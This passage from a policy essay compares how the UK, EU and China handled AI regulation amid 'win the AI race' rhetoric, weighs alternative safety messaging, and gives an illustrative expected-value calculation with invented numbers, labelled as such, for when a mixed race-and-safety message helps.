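The Labour government promised binding rules in 2024 and later postponed them itself, so no election explains the change. The hybrid message doesn't explain it either, since ministers mostly argued for AI as a source of growth and better public services. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed the AI bill to align with Trump's administration. That September, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies pledged to invest about £31 billion in Britain. A government with those priorities has a strong reason to avoid a law that binds American developers, and hardly any reason to stop its scientists from studying loss of control. The government roughly followed this pattern, delaying the bill while letting the research continue.

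#### The European Union

The EU relaxed its rules although the "win the AI race" message was even less prominent there. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI because it foresaw no agreement on the text. The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

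European leaders also talked about a race, but they were mostly afraid of being left behind. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report on competitiveness that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of its own regulations. Nobody was proposing to build up a European lead and then use it to make AI safer. So governments can loosen AI rules without hearing the hybrid message.

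The EU also kept more of its safety rules than the United States did. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. This is probably partly because the AI Act is legally harder to change. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while amending the Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and the member states. The legal form of a safety measure may matter more for its survival than the argument that produced it.

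#### China

China is the strongest counterexample to the idea that ambition in AI crowds out rules. Its government has promoted AI since 2017, and since 2023 it has required security assessments of many chatbots before the public can use them. Those assessments mostly check for politically forbidden content, so they reveal little about the risk of losing control of AI. But the government still made them mandatory while trying to lead in AI.

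It is also doubtful whether the Chinese government is in the race that Americans describe. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and the government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says more cautiously that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing. But the plan could omit secret government work, and the heads of several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI.

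American race talk may itself be changing Chinese policy. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who argued for guardrails. *Beyond the AI Race*, which Xiao wrote from Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise describes race language as reshaping how policymakers in both countries see their relationship.

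### Would another message have done better?

A pure warning avoids giving officials a reason to race. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause that no government granted. Yet within eight months Biden had signed his executive order on AI and 28 countries had signed the Bletchley declaration. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises such warnings but also treats them as effective. It argues that talk of extinction drew regulators away from present harms and towards hypothetical future systems, and gives Biden's order as an example.

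The letter came out about a week after GPT-4 and four months after ChatGPT, so the technology may have frightened governments more than the signatories did. Its results did not last in Washington either. Still, 2023 was a better year for the safety half than any year since, and most of that year's warnings did not include a plan for winning the race.

A pure warning is weak because it doesn't address what happens if China keeps going. Vance told the New York Times that he had read one of the starkest warnings, the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which a race with China leads to disaster, and that he was worried. In the same interview, he objected that China might not join a pause. A warning that doesn't answer this objection will persuade mainly people who were already inclined to caution.

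Another option is to describe the race itself as the danger, to the winner as well as the loser. Rendall and colleagues do this by listing three risks: that the other side wins, that racing leads to war, and that humanity loses control of the result. They want the United States to improve safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. The one article that changed opinions in the GovAI experiment warned of the race in a similar way. If a minister asks about China, an advocate can answer that the Chinese would lose too. But the minister has to believe that Beijing agrees, and he may reasonably want more evidence than a plan that leaves out AGI.

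People who still wanted the hybrid message could have attached firmer conditions to it. Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei could have asked for chip controls and a testing law in the same bill, or named the test result at which a leader should stop. Trump might have ignored those requests as well. But because the requests would have been specific, officials would have had to reject them rather than postpone them, as they could with a vague message.

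### When is a mixed message worth sending?

The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the hybrid message leads a government to adopt both halves with probability *p*, which brings a benefit *B* compared with sending no message. With probability *q* the government adopts only the race half, which does harm *H*. Otherwise the government ignores the message and nothing changes. On average the message helps only if

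*pB* > *qH*.

Suppose full adoption has probability *p* = 0.2 and benefit *B* = 100, while race-only adoption has probability *q* = 0.6 and harm *H* = 50. The expected benefit, *pB*, is 20 and the expected harm, *qH*, is 30, so the message does more harm than good. Because race-only adoption is three times as likely as full adoption, the message would do more good than harm only if *B* were more than three times *H*.

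But governments that adopted the race half also kept some safety work. If *s* is the share of the full benefit that survives, a race-only result is worth *sB* − *H*, and the message helps if *pB* + *q*(*sB* − *H*) is above zero.

| Share of the safety benefit that survives | Value of a race-only result | Average value of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −10 |
| 1/6 | −33 | 0 |
| 1/4 | −25 | +5 |
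| 1/2 | 0 | +20 |

With these numbers, the message becomes worthwhile once a sixth of the safety benefit survives. It therefore matters a lot whether CAISI's secret tests lead to fixes, because a test that nobody acts on adds nothing to *s*, however many models the centre examines.

Both probabilities should also include only the change the message causes. If a government already had a 50% chance of racing without safeguards and the message raised it to 60%, *q* is 0.1, and the harm term falls from 30 to 5. The same correction applies to *p*. If the message raised the chance of full adoption by only two percentage points, the benefit term is 2, and the harm again outweighs the benefit unless some safety work survives. Both corrections are probably large for the United States. Trump's advisers already had their own reasons to race, and Biden's officials had begun to combine leadership with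 safeguards before Aschenbrenner, Altman or Amodei told them to.
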